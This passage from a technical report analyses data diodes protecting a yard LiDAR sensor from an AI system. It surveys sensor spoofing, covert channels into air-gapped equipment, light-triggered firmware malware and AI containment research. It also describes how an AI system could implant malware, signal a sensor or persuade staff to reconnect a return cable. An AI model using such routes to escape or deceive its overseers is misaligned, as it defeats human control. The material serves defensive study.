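Guidance for military networks is only slightly firmer. A *cross-domain solution* is a guarded connection between networks with different security classifications. Under a US Defense Department requirement reproduced by STIG Viewer (2015), hardware that enforces the direction is preferable but not mandatory for these connections in high-risk settings. The requirement also forbids any connection between the two networks beyond the specified one-way flow. In the yard, that would rule out a shared management network. Removing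 that network could improve security more than installing an expensive diode and leaving a second cable that bypasses it.

Outsiders can learn little about how these military products perform. Daughety and colleagues point out that US defence and intelligence agencies manage and test most of them, and that neither the specifications nor the evaluation results can be independently checked. Daughety and colleagues were proposing an alternative built on formally verified software, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of existing products. Even so, a civilian buyer can read Fox's security target but not the equivalent for many military systems.

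### Exporting plant data to an AI system

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which addresses AI in industrial plants. The nine security agencies involved come from seven countries and include the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Germany and the UK.

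CISA recommends that plants push data to an AI system instead of letting the system log in and fetch them. An intermediary can also collect the data and pass them on. Either way, the AI system should have no "persistent inbound access" to the plant. When data must go to a business network, CISA calls for "one-way transfer patterns and audited staging buffers". A staging buffer holds data between the two networks, and auditing it means recording what passes through.

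This is close to the arrangement in the loading yard, but it does not require a diode. An operator could follow the advice on pushing data by using an outbound-only firewall rule, which can still let replies through to the sensor. The word "persistent" also does not rule out temporary access.

CISA suggests exporting only the features or summaries that the AI system needs. In the yard, a small computer on the mast could turn the point cloud into a list of boxes with positions and sizes. The office would receive far less data, and an intruder there would learn less about the site. But the mast would need more software, and nobody could check the original points to find out why a count was wrong.

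Several other recommendations concern what happens after the AI system has read the data. CISA advises operators to limit AI control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a way to return to manual operation or conventional automation. It says that systems such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. It also suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors. A diode cannot stop a false report, but in the yard, a wire loop under the tarmac could expose one by independently counting vehicles at the barrier.

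### Signing measurements before they leave

A diode protects the sensor from the office but does not protect the measurements once they arrive there. The AI system's computer could alter the stored point cloud and label it as data from the mast. Researchers at a US Department of Energy laboratory have built a device that addresses this problem at the sensor.

Savannah River National Laboratory's *Authenticated Sensor Interface Device* describes a unit that connects directly to a sensor. The unit accepts digital data, voltages, 4–20 milliamp signals and the outputs of common temperature sensors. Small processors handle the data without an operating system, which leaves less software for an intruder to attack.

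The device is useful because of the order of its steps. The sensor half reads the measurement and authenticates it, typically by using a secret key to compute a short code from the reading. The data and the code then cross an opto-isolated diode to the transmission half. The key stays on the sensor side, and without it, someone who later changes the reading cannot produce a matching code. If the device added the code after the diode, an intruder in the transmission half could authenticate false readings.

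The device can also send data to several recipients over separate one-way paths, so one recipient cannot tamper with another's copy. In the yard, the dispatcher's company and an outside auditor could each receive the same authenticated point cloud. The auditor could then make its own count and compare it with the AI system's.

Authentication shows where a reading came from, but not whether it is true. If a tarpaulin covered the LiDAR unit, the point cloud would still be authenticated, even though it showed only the tarpaulin. The laboratory's design includes a tamper-indicating enclosure, which helps reveal interference with the electronics but does not protect the scene in front of the sensor.

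Savannah River reports that it has tested the device with a field sensor and is developing a second generation. This is evidence that a sensor connection can include both authentication and a diode. The description is partly an invitation to companies that might commercialise the design, and it gives no error rates, speeds or length of service. It therefore doesn't show whether the device could handle a LiDAR unit's 12,480 packets a second.

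### Sharing an instrument with nuclear inspectors

Savannah River lists oversight by outside agencies among the uses of its device. A demanding example is nuclear safeguards, in which international inspectors check that a plant is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors may want a copy of the signal from the operator's own scale or tank gauge instead of installing another instrument. Both parties then need to know that the connection supplying the copy cannot disturb the plant and that the operator cannot alter the copy.

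A branch can disturb an instrument without sending it any data. Suppose a tank gauge on a 4–20 milliamp loop runs from a 24-volt supply, needs at least 12 volts to work and feeds a 500-ohm control-room input. At 20 milliamps, the input uses 10 volts, which leaves 14 volts for the gauge.

Now the inspectors add their own 250-ohm input to the same loop. At 20 milliamps, the two inputs together would need 15 volts, leaving the gauge only 9. The highest current the gauge can now produce is

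(24 − 12) / (500 + 250) = 0.016 amps, or 16 milliamps

On the gauge's scale, 16 milliamps means three-quarters full, so the control room would never see a reading above that, however full the tank was. A broken wire in the inspectors' equipment would be worse, because it would interrupt the loop and the operator would lose the reading.

An isolation amplifier avoids most of this. It connects across the control room's existing input, copies the voltage there and draws almost no current. A diode after the amplifier can carry the copy to the inspectors. The engineer still has to test what happens when the amplifier loses power or its input short-circuits, since a short circuit could drop the operator's reading to zero. Protective resistors between the amplifier and the loop can prevent that.

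The same precaution applies to a second reader of the yard's LiDAR feed. An optical splitter that divides the light evenly gives each reader at most half of it, so an engineer has to check that both receivers still get enough. If they don't, adding an auditor's receiver may cause the AI system to lose packets.

### The US defence trial

The US Defense Department tested a cheaper kind of diode on building equipment in a project that began in August 2019. Military bases want readings from meters, heating systems and other equipment, but connecting these to outside networks exposes them to attack. Fend, a small US company, developed the diode to be easy to install, and an Army research laboratory in Champaign, Illinois, helped test it. SERDP-ESTCP, the department's environmental research programmes, gives the background in *2021 ESTCP Project of the Year Award for Installation Energy and Water*.

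Dunn and Patel, in *Physical Cybersecurity*, set out the three parts of the trial:

- Army and Navy security teams tried to penetrate, disrupt and disable the diode.
- Engineers sent data across it in four formats: BACnet, LonTalk and Modbus, which building and industrial equipment use, and FTP, an older protocol for transferring files.
- The Army laboratory installed diodes in working buildings to see how they performed over a longer period.

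The attackers did not send data backward through the device or disable it. Data in all four formats crossed, and the diodes in the buildings ran continuously. These results suggest that ordinary building equipment can work behind a diode without extensive setup on site.

The attack tests are the strongest part of this evidence because the teams came from the Army and Navy, not the company selling the diode. However, Dunn and Patel summarise the outcome as "performed as expected", without saying how many attacks the teams tried or how long they spent. The long-term result is equally hard to interpret without the number of units, the months of service and the share of readings lost. Such figures can matter a lot, because in Story and den Besten's bench tests a program could look reliable at one speed and fail often at another.

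Vendors had a large part in both the trial and its publicity. Dunn worked for Fend, and Patel for the Army laboratory. According to Fend, the security company OPSWAT bought it in December 2024. OPSWAT now uses the trial in its marketing. It also says that a vulnerability scanner found no critical issues, but such scanners look mainly for known flaws in software and settings, so a clean result is weak evidence that data can travel in only one direction.

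Besides a diode, the Fend device contains processors that communicate with the protected equipment, because some equipment, such as a Modbus meter, sends a reading only when it receives a request. The processor that sends the request has to be on the sensor side, where it can also affect the meter. An operator therefore has to trust that processor's firmware and find out how the company updates it.

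The published cost comparison favours the diode but leaves out the firewall, the alternative most sites would consider. According to the award notice, older diodes often cost more than $100,000 per connection, and Fend's costs one-twentieth as much, or about $5,000. SERDP-ESTCP compares this with sending staff to collect hard drives, which can cost thousands of dollars and deliver data that are six months old. A yard manager would want a comparison with a firewall that includes the staff time needed to maintain each device. A more useful trial would test both against the same attacks and run them in similar buildings for a year.

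SERDP-ESTCP also acknowledges that some equipment needs extra hardware to convert its data, that a diode may be unsuitable for a system that needs a two-way connection, and that some projects may exceed the diode's capacity. Fend's announcements list models from 5 megabits to 10 gigabits a second, and the slowest could carry only 4% of the yard's 125-megabit LiDAR stream.

The trial concerned meters and controllers, not AI. SERDP-ESTCP suggests that, as a future benefit, these diodes could make building data available to cloud services that use machine learning. According to the vendor's slides, *Physically Block Cyberattacks*, the Defense Department's cybersecurity criteria for building controls have recommended diodes since October 2023.

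### Connections that bypass the protection

Fox's security target, the military requirement and the model nuclear layout all depend on there being no other route between the two sides. Contractors and maintenance staff often have a good reason to create one. In a well-known nuclear case, that mistake defeated a firewall, and it would have defeated a diode too.

In January 2003, the Slammer worm spread from a contractor's network to that of the company operating the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, through a line that bypassed the firewall. It then reached the plant's network and disabled a display of safety readings for nearly five hours. The reactor was already out of service for repairs, and staff still had analogue instruments.

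The Slammer worm fit in a single UDP packet and needed no reply, so it could have passed through a diode pointing into the plant. A diode pointing out of the plant would have stopped it only if the contractor's line had also gone through the diode.

The yard's technician may be similarly tempted to connect a temporary return fibre, because reinstalling firmware from the top of a mast is unpleasant and the fibre would let a colleague do it from the office. Before leaving, the technician should remove every temporary cable and repeat a simple test. In the splitter design described earlier, the mast's receive port gets light only from the mast's own transmitter, so the port should go dark when the technician unplugs that transmitter's fibre. Any remaining light is coming from somewhere else.

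## What attack experiments show about remaining ways into a sensor

A LiDAR unit has to take in light through its window to measure anything, so this path stays open even when a technician has checked the fibre and found the mast's receive port dark. The unit's detector also responds to light from other sources at the same wavelength as its own laser, and no change to the cable affects that. Researchers have used this path to activate malware already inside a unit and to feed false measurements to units that were working normally.

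### Malware that waits for a light signal

Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, seem to have come closest to sending a command into a LiDAR unit without using its cable. They wrote malware for an Ouster OS1-128, and Ouster's engineers helped them build it into the unit's firmware in a closed test environment. The malware did nothing until the unit picked up a particular light signal from a handheld emitter, then altered the point cloud inside the unit before the data reached the network.

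Without the malware implanted earlier, the unit would not have treated the light as an instruction. The experiment doesn't show that units on sale contain such malware or that an outsider could install it. Hallyburton and Pajic say the experiment reveals no inherent weakness in Ouster's products.

The signal had to last about 0.4 seconds and did not need careful aiming. Indoors, it worked from about 150 feet (46 metres), even when the operator pointed the emitter at a wall or ceiling and only reflections reached the sensor. It also worked between floors through a stairwell. Outdoors, it worked from about 300 feet (91 metres) with the sensor on a tripod. It also worked from the roadside when the sensor was on a car passing at up to about 35 miles an hour (56 km/h).

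Hallyburton and Pajic say that all their trials "ultimately activated the malware", so some trials may have taken repeated attempts. They describe a selection of conditions and give no success rate. In outdoor runs with a moving sensor, ambient light, probably sunlight, occasionally activated the malware by accident. An attempt to activate it through the window of a commercial building failed.

They then tested the malware on a self-driving vehicle with unmodified driving software. From about 100 feet (30 metres), the operator triggered three effects:

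- The malware stopped the point cloud, and the vehicle made an emergency stop.
- It added false people to the vehicle's path, and the vehicle tried to avoid them and then abandoned its mission.
- It deleted the points from a traffic barrel, and the vehicle drove into the barrel.

Hallyburton and Pajic report one demonstration of each effect, so the tests show that these outcomes are possible but not how often they would occur. The vehicle's cameras were working normally but did not prevent the collision.

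The person holding the emitter cannot see the sensor's data and can find out whether the malware received the signal only by watching what the vehicle does. The signal also only selects among effects that somebody programmed in advance.

### When the AI system is the attacker

The AI system in the yard's office has no handheld emitter. To repeat the attack, it would need to control another light source that the LiDAR unit can detect, and the unit would already have to contain malware that responds to that source.

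A second LiDAR unit on an ordinary two-way cable seems the most likely source of the signal, because it emits laser pulses and accepts commands over the network. Hallyburton and Pajic built their emitter from a LiDAR-based source, but they modified it to point in a fixed direction and added a controller for the signal. The network commands in a unit's manual probably couldn't make an unmodified unit do the same. A different implant might respond to a simpler signal, such as the second unit switching on and off. The operator can remove this possibility by fitting a diode to every LiDAR unit in the yard and keeping the controls for any infrared floodlights off the AI system's network.

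The implant is harder to obtain, but the AI system might have had a chance to install one before the diode was fitted, when the cable still carried data both ways and the office computer could send firmware to the mast. Reinstalling the firmware during the conversion would remove a simple implant, but a more sophisticated one might fake the update. A site that distrusts its AI system should therefore fit the diode before the system first runs, or replace the sensor when it fits the diode.

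The AI system would have one advantage over a person with an emitter, because it reads the point cloud and could see whether its signal had worked. Light would carry commands up to the sensor and the diode would carry the response down to the office, forming a two-way connection. Such a connection is consistent with the noninterference proof, which assumed that the AI system could not change the sensor's environment.

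How much the AI system would gain by falsifying the sensor's point cloud depends on who else uses the sensor. If the point cloud goes only to the AI system, falsifying it achieves almost nothing, because the system can already report any count. Hiding a person or a lorry matters more if a crane or an outside auditor relies on the same sensor, which is a good reason to give the crane its own.

### Spoofing, where the light is the false data

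An attacker can spoof a LiDAR unit without malware by shining a laser at the sensor, which records the attacker's pulses as reflections of its own pulses. Because the false data comes from the laser, the attacker has to keep it on the sensor for as long as the deception lasts. In Hallyburton and Pajic's attack, by contrast, a brief signal was enough to start the malware, which then produced the false data.

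Most earlier spoofing experiments used stationary or slow-moving sensors at short range. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed a laser at a car from up to 110 metres away as it approached at up to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, the laser hid a pedestrian from the object-detection software with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away. They give 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

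Those runs measured what the software detected, not how a self-driving car would respond. In separate tests at much lower speeds, driving software controlled the vehicle. At 5 km/h, the vehicle hit an inflatable mock car that the laser had hidden. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. The fake-wall attack only works on sensors that fire in a predictable pattern, and many newer models do not.

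Newer LiDAR units may also use pulse fingerprinting, which marks each pulse so that the unit can recognise its own reflections. Manufacturers introduced it to stop neighbouring units from interfering with each other, but it makes spoofing harder too. On two Hesai models with this feature, an existing hiding method removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area. A new method by Sato and colleagues removed 96% on one model and 100% on the other.

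The new method's results on a moving car are harder to interpret. At 60 km/h, its success rate fell to 50% when the pedestrian was 20 to 30 metres away, although at that distance the software detected the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without an attack. Sato and colleagues encourage manufacturers to strengthen fingerprinting, but warn that extra pulses could endanger people's eyes and shorten the sensor's range.

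Electromagnetic interference, as well as light, can corrupt the measurements. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes how it can disturb the circuits that receive the laser light and the parts that steer the beam. In tests on a moving car, an attacker with an antenna hid objects in more than 80% of attempts. The attacker had to be within four metres, and the car was travelling below 10 km/h. To do the same, an AI system would need to control a suitable transmitter within a few metres of the LiDAR unit.

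### False measurements cross the diode unchanged

A diode carries false points to the office just as it carries true ones. Checking the packet format would not catch them, because they arrive in valid packets from the real sensor. Authentication would not catch them either, since a device like Savannah River's would correctly confirm which sensor produced them.

A mirror can make a LiDAR unit plot an object in the wrong place using only the unit's own light. Suppose a mirror 20 metres from the mast reflects the beam to a lorry 15 metres from the mirror. The pulse travels 20 + 15 = 35 metres each way. The unit calculates positions as if pulses travel in a straight line, so it plots a lorry 35 metres away, behind the mirror, where there may be only a fence. Pulse fingerprinting cannot detect this, because the reflected pulse is the sensor's own.

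Researchers have used roadside mirrors to make a real vehicle brake for an object that was not there. The experiments, reported in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), used one family of spinning LiDAR units at low speed in clear, dry weather.

Software can remove many of these mirror images. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for large flat surfaces that might be mirrors. A solid mirror blocks the direct view of anything behind it, so points that appear to lie there are suspect. The filter classifies them as reflections if they are also unusually dark and keep appearing over several scans. On nine recordings of a real mirror attack, the filter removed 96.31% of the false vehicle's points and kept 99.99% of the points that did not come from reflections.

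Bouferroum and colleagues tested the filter's effect on driving only in simulation. Their work also covers only fixed, flat mirrors that add an object, not moving mirrors or mirrors that hide something.

False measurements can steer an AI system even when it works correctly. If an attacker uses a laser to hide one of twenty lorries in the yard from the sensor, the AI system reports nineteen and the barrier opens, without the attacker breaking into any computer. An accident could do the same. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that an unfortunate reflection can cause the same kind of error as an attacker's laser.

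Researchers disagree about how easily software could notice false points. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), points from a jamming attack can't be statistically distinguished from real ones using the point cloud alone. Sato and colleagues expect their hiding attacks to be easy to detect because the attacks leave a distinctive random scatter of points. Both could be right if each false point looks ordinary but the overall pattern does not.

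Malware inside the sensor can avoid leaving such a pattern. Hallyburton and Pajic created false people whose point density was within 5% of that of real people in the same scene. In one long recording, a program trained to find people reported the false person in 77% of frames. *ATLAS* (2026) notes that spoofing tests have mostly used early detection programs that examine one scan at a time, so there is less evidence about newer programs that compare several scans.

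If an AI model can read and receives camera images, someone could also try to give it instructions by holding up a sign. A diode would pass the sign to the model along with the rest of the scene. This attack would be harder with LiDAR because a point cloud mostly shows shapes, but some units also record how reflective each surface is, which might make large letters readable.

### Components that work in both directions

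Some components can pick up signals even though nobody installed them as sensors. An LED emits light when current flows through it, but it also produces a small current when light shines on it. A loudspeaker uses current to move a cone, and sound that moves the cone produces a current. Malicious firmware can read these signals if the component connects to a suitable input on the processor.

Kühnapfel, Preußler and colleagues (2021), in *LaserShark*, sent data into office equipment by aiming a laser that cost about €150 at its indicator lights. They report a speed of 18,200 bits a second over 25 metres. To get data out, they made an LED flicker and read it with a telescope and a sensitive light detector, at 100,000 bits a second.

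The laser attack worked only if the equipment already contained malicious firmware and the laser had a clear line of sight, although it could shine through window glass. Suitable hardware is common. Kühnapfel and colleagues checked the specifications of 1,394 circuit boards and found that 679 had LEDs on the right kind of processor connection.

The next table compares this with other published ways of sending data into isolated equipment. Most of the figures come from earlier work surveyed by Kühnapfel and colleagues and by Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025) in *Talking to the Airgap*. The last column is calculated from the data rate.

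| Signal and receiving component | Distance | Bits per second | Time to send a 32-bit command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser to an indicator LED | 25 m | 18,200 | 1.8 milliseconds |
| Radio to a circuit board with no radio | 20 m | 1,000 | 32 milliseconds |
| Infrared light to a camera | 130 m | 100 | 0.32 seconds |
| Ultrasound to a loudspeaker | 9 m | 10 | 3.2 seconds |
| Heat to a temperature sensor | 0.4 m | 0.002 | 4.4 hours |

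The infrared figures are uncertain. For a channel using security cameras, Kühnapfel and colleagues list only 20 to 40 bits a second and say that nobody had measured the exact distance.

The radio result is the hardest for an inspector to deal with, because the receiving boards contained no part meant to receive radio. Copper tracks on the board acted as an antenna, and malicious code read the signal through an ordinary input. All 14 devices that Staat and colleagues tested were sensitive to radio. A buyer who opens a LiDAR unit and finds no radio receiver therefore can't conclude that the unit is unable to receive radio signals.

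The transmitter was powerful, at about 20 watts. At 20 metres, about 6% of the bits arrived wrong, which standard error correction could repair. Staat and colleagues also mention speeds of up to 100,000 bits a second, but at that speed they sent only a test pattern of alternating ones and zeros. They tested the boards without their cases, and in a separate test a metal enclosure blocked the signal. A LiDAR unit needs a window, so it cannot be fully enclosed in metal, and someone would have to measure how much radio energy gets in.

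In the yard, the AI system would have trouble sending a signal because the office computer has indicator lights but no powerful laser with a telescope, and ordinary LEDs are probably far too weak to reach another LED on the mast. The risk is greater if an installer puts the computers for both ends of a unidirectional gateway in the same cabinet. Over a few centimetres, even weak light, sound or heat might carry a short command to malware on the other side.

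Separate cabinets, equipment without loudspeakers and opaque covers over indicator lights would prevent most of these attacks cheaply. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, KIT (2021), a *LaserShark* researcher says that critical computer systems need optical protection as well as conventional security measures.

### Defences and their limits

Hallyburton and Pajic think operators should first protect the sensor's firmware, then verify what the sensor is running, and only then rely on checking its output. They tested none of these defences against their attack.

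Firmware protection usually means that the unit accepts only code with the manufacturer's digital signature. Hallyburton and Pajic identify three gaps. Some sensors may not check signatures at all. Malware added before the manufacturer signs the code will carry a valid signature. The signature may not cover calibration files or settings, which can also change the sensor's output.

They therefore also recommend supply-chain checks, such as vetting suppliers, buying from more than one and having an independent party audit the firmware. A yard that buys one LiDAR unit has little power to demand an audit, but a port or carmaker that buys thousands could make an audit a condition of purchase.

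Firmware attestation lets another computer check which code a device is running. Typically, the checking computer sends the device a new random number. The device combines it with a summary of its memory, protects the answer with a secret key and sends it back. Because the number changes each time, malware cannot simply replay an old answer.

A diode complicates attestation because the random number has to travel towards the sensor. The checking computer therefore has to be on the mast, from where it can send signed results down to the office. Attestation can catch code changed after approval, but not malware in the approved version. Hallyburton and Pajic also warn that attestation could add delays and new points of failure, and say it is not yet standard for sensors.

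An optical filter over the window has to let the sensor's own laser light through, so it can block light at other wavelengths but not an attacker's light at the same wavelength. A shade covering directions the sensor does not need would block some light sources, though Hallyburton and Pajic's indoor tests show that a signal can also arrive by reflection.

A second, independent sensor works best as a check if the same signal cannot fool both. Some robots work out their position by comparing LiDAR measurements with a map, and the spoofing attack in *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) detected such attacks by comparing the LiDAR's estimate with inertial sensors, which measure the robot's movement without using light. The mast in the yard doesn't move, so a simpler check there is whether a fence post appears in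 the same place in every scan. This would reveal a broad attack, but not one that affects only the points from a single lorry.

Sato and colleagues say that combining different sensors generally improves robustness but is currently far from a sufficient defence. Each extra sensor costs money and may give attackers another way in. Hallyburton and Pajic say that when only a few sensors disagree, it may be impossible to tell which one is wrong.

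The yard barrier's controller could open it only when the AI system's count and a separate count from the wire loop are both below twenty. An attacker would then have to falsify both counts. If only one count were below twenty, the controller would not have to identify the faulty sensor, because the barrier would stay closed and lorries would wait until somebody came to look. The comparison has to run in the barrier's own controller, because an AI system that made the comparison could ignore the loop.

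## One-way hardware in designs for containing AI, and the incidents of 2026

The yard's barrier controller lets the AI system report a number but makes the decision itself. AI safety researchers proposed a similar division long before any AI system seemed capable enough to need it. They worried mostly about an AI's outputs, so their designs include little about sensor cables.

### An AI that only answers questions

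In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined one way to make a superintelligent system safer: an "Oracle AI" that acts in the world only by answering questions. An Oracle with flawed goals could pursue them only through its answers, whereas a system that controlled robots or bank accounts could pursue them directly. They found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

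The vehicle counter behind a diode is a very limited Oracle. It reads the point cloud and produces a number, which is its only output if the operator has removed the office computer's other connections.

An AI system can still affect the world through its reports, because people ask questions intending to act on the answers. For example, a dispatcher may send a lorry to bay 4 because the system reported that the bay was empty. The operator could prevent this by ignoring the reports, but then there would be no reason to run the system. A good record makes the problem worse, because a dispatcher who has seen a thousand correct counts probably won't go outside to check the next one.

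An Oracle might also try to persuade people to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tested this by playing the AI in conversations with a gatekeeper who could release him. He often won, but some gatekeepers refused to release him. The games were informal, so they show that such persuasion can work on some people but don't measure how often an AI would succeed.

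Truthful answers can also cause harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that gives public advice without knowing whether a defender or an attacker is reading it. In one of the paper's games, a treasure lies in one of two places and each player picks a place to search. If only one player picks the right place, that player scores 1 and the other scores 0. Otherwise, each scores one half.

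Without advice, both players average one half. If only the defender learns the location, the defender's average rises to three quarters, but if both learn it, the average falls back to one half. In the yard, a public screen that shows drivers which entrance is quiet also shows thieves. In some other games Mattsson and colleagues studied, the AI can help the defender alone by revealing part of what it knows.

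Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, looked for ways to remove an Oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers. One of their designs rewards the Oracle only for answers that nobody reads. In the yard, a random draw could send one count in a hundred to a sealed log instead of the dispatcher's screen, and training could reward the AI system only when those hidden counts matched the wire loop's. The system would get no reward for a count that somebody reads, so it would gain nothing by using that count to steer the lorries.

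That design works only if training gives the system that aim and no other. A diode's operation doesn't depend on the system's aims, but it does nothing about the count.

### Why an air gap was not enough

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, turned from the AI's answers to the computers it runs on. They sorted containment measures by how much they hinder the researchers who have to work with them:

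- Light containment uses ordinary tools such as firewalls and sandboxes (software that confines a program).
- Medium containment adds modest costs, for example through specialised hardware or outside supervision.
- Heavy containment accepts severe handicaps, such as allowing the AI to answer only a few yes/no questions.

They expected researchers in a competitive race to refuse heavy containment for fear of falling behind. A diode on a sensor cable is probably medium containment. It is inexpensive, but it prevents the AI system from requesting a different scan.

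Babcock and colleagues distrusted light containment because every major sandboxing product they looked up in a public database of software flaws had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. Their search is now nine years old, so it cannot show how secure current products are, but it supports the case for hardware that does not depend on bug-free software.

They did not think an air gap was sufficient either. Disconnecting a laboratory from the internet does not stop an AI from falsifying its own tests, interfering with the monitoring system or leaving a dormant copy of itself in the firmware of an attached device. The yard's diode stops the AI from copying itself to the LiDAR unit, but it can't protect the office computer's own disk or network card, because the AI system has to use those to run.

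A one-way sensor feed also works against another of their precautions, limiting what the AI learns about the people guarding it. A LiDAR unit above the yard shows when the technician climbs the mast, how long the visit lasts and when nobody is around, and the diode lets all of this through. Before fitting the diode, the technician could narrow the scan window to leave out the mast and the office door.

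Babcock and colleagues warn that an action that releases an AI may look harmless, especially to someone who does not understand why plugging in a cable matters. In the yard, for example, the AI system could use a fault message to ask for the "missing" return fibre. They see an advantage in how few people need to deal with a contained AI, since an organisation can screen and train them carefully. But those people may face extremely clever trickery.

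They presented containment as a way to test an AI while researchers work on making it safe by other means. They did not consider it a long-term solution.

### Guillotine: separate circuits and a kill switch

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a hypervisor design that extends containment to the wiring of the processor. A hypervisor is a layer that controls what other software on a computer can reach. An ordinary hypervisor shares processor circuits with the programs it supervises, and a program can sometimes learn about the hypervisor from traces left in those circuits.

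Guillotine gives the AI model its own processor cores, which have no electrical connection to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores are connected to the model's memory and can read or change it while the model is paused. Observation therefore works in only one direction, and as with a diode, the AI cannot use software to get around this because the wires do not exist.

The model and the devices can still influence each other. To use a network, a disk or a motor, the model writes a request in a small shared area of memory and alerts the hypervisor, which examines the request, operates the device itself and puts the result in the shared area. Mickens and colleagues call every such channel a port, whether it carries inputs or outputs. In the yard, the hypervisor could accept the point cloud and refuse every request to the LiDAR unit, but the refusal would depend on software.

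The design has six levels of isolation. At the lowest, the model can use its permitted ports normally. "Probation" restricts some inputs or outputs, and "severed" blocks them all while leaving the model's memory open to inspection. The other three are physical:

- "Offline" powers down the machines and disconnects their cables.
- "Decapitation" damages the cables, so that somebody has to replace them.
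- "Immolation" destroys the equipment by means such as fire or flooding.

The hypervisor and the administrators' control console also exchange regular signals. If either stops receiving the other's signals, the system goes offline. The yard's operator could use part of this idea by setting the barrier to stay shut whenever counts stop arriving.

Guillotine depends on a program that recognises when an AI is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues sketch some options for this detector but treat it as a black box. They published a design without a prototype, so there are no measurements of Guillotine's speed or resistance to attack.

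### Governable AI: a rule in place of a missing wire

An AI system that controls a vehicle has to send commands, so a diode that blocked all of them would make it useless. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) put a rule-checking module between the AI and the actuators, the parts that steer, brake or otherwise move the machine. If the AI commands too sharp a turn, the module can reduce the angle to the permitted maximum. Digital signatures are meant to prevent anyone from replacing the module or its rules unnoticed.

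In one experiment, the language model GPT-4o-mini planned routes across small grid maps that contained impassable squares. On its own, it succeeded in 90% of trials on 3×3 maps, 70% on 5×5 maps and 10% on 7×7 maps. When the module rejected illegal moves and prompted the model to try again, the model succeeded in every trial. The module had exact information about which squares were impassable, whereas a module at the yard's barrier would need the wire loop or another independent source to supply the number of lorries inside.

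A separate test is closer to the purpose of a diode. A program standing in for a malicious AI tried to open the port that controls the actuators, and the operating system blocked it. Wang and colleagues had added a rule that reserves the port for the checking module, even if another program has administrator rights.

The path from that program to the actuator still existed, and software blocked it. The rule identified the port by its file name and the module by its process number, so it relied on the operating system to report both correctly. A security chip checks at start-up that nobody has altered the system's software, but this check would not find a flaw already present when the developer signed the software.

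Wang and colleagues also offer a formal proof that the actuators receive only acceptable commands, even from an AI of "infinite intelligence". The proof assumes that people can write a rule that makes every command acceptable, which would be the hard part in the yard. It then shows that signatures ensure the module loads that rule.

Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as a robot soldering the AI's output port directly to an actuator's circuits. The argument for a diode also excludes them, since it assumes that nobody runs a wire around the diode. But an opponent limited to software could defeat Wang and colleagues' barrier by finding a suitable bug, whereas no bug could make a diode send data backward, because its receiving end has no light source. Like Moon and Varshney's verified framework, the rule module is better suited to the yard's barrier than to the sensor cable.

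### Data centres that protect the model

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) also includes data diodes, but for a different purpose. RAND, a US research organisation, proposes data centres for running trained AI models where even the most capable foreign governments could not steal the models or tamper with them. The design divides the computers into separate areas and combines diodes with formally verified rules for moving data between the areas. It protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its algorithms and the data that users send it.

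The diode in the yard protects a device from an AI system, while RAND's diodes mainly protect an AI system from people. Some of RAND's barriers might also make it harder for a model to escape, but the design still has to let the model's answers leave the building, and emergency services or military staff would act on them.

Restricting the outgoing link protects the weights much better than it protects the people reading the answers. Mickens and colleagues mention a model with 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. If each answer could secretly carry 1,000 bytes of the weights, a thief would need 810 million answers to obtain the whole model, but a single answer could contain a harmful instruction.

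RAND says limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make these data centres unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says proven technologies are sufficient to build one today, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps.

The designs differ in both what they restrict and how much anyone has tested:

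| Design | What it restricts | What enforces the restriction | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diode on the yard's cable | Anything sent from the AI side to the LiDAR unit | Missing optical parts | Link tests and certification, but no trial with an AI system |
| Guillotine, by Mickens and colleagues | All of a model's inputs and outputs | Separate circuits, supervising software and kill switches | A design only |
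| Governable AI, by Wang and colleagues | Commands to actuators | Rule-checking software and an operating-system rule | A small prototype |
| Secure data centres, by RAND | Theft of a model and tampering with it | Separate areas, diodes and verified protocols | A proposed design |

### Physical limits and persuasion

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise a 2025 RAND report, arguing that even a superintelligent AI would have to obey physics and mathematics, and that engineers can build safeguards on those limits. The report disputes the view, held by some, that such an AI would get around any of these barriers in a way no human had imagined. They present their argument as a hypothesis to test and do not claim that perfect containment is possible.

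This approach separates a safeguard's "primitives", the basic physical or mathematical facts it relies on, from the practices that people must follow to keep it working. For a diode, the primitive is that a computer with no light source cannot send light down a fibre. The practices include locking the box and keeping the maintenance laptop off the office network.

In the paper's main example, two people try to exchange a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan becomes more capable, the two people move their keys offline and shield their equipment against radio signals. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a list of random keys that they share in advance and use only once.

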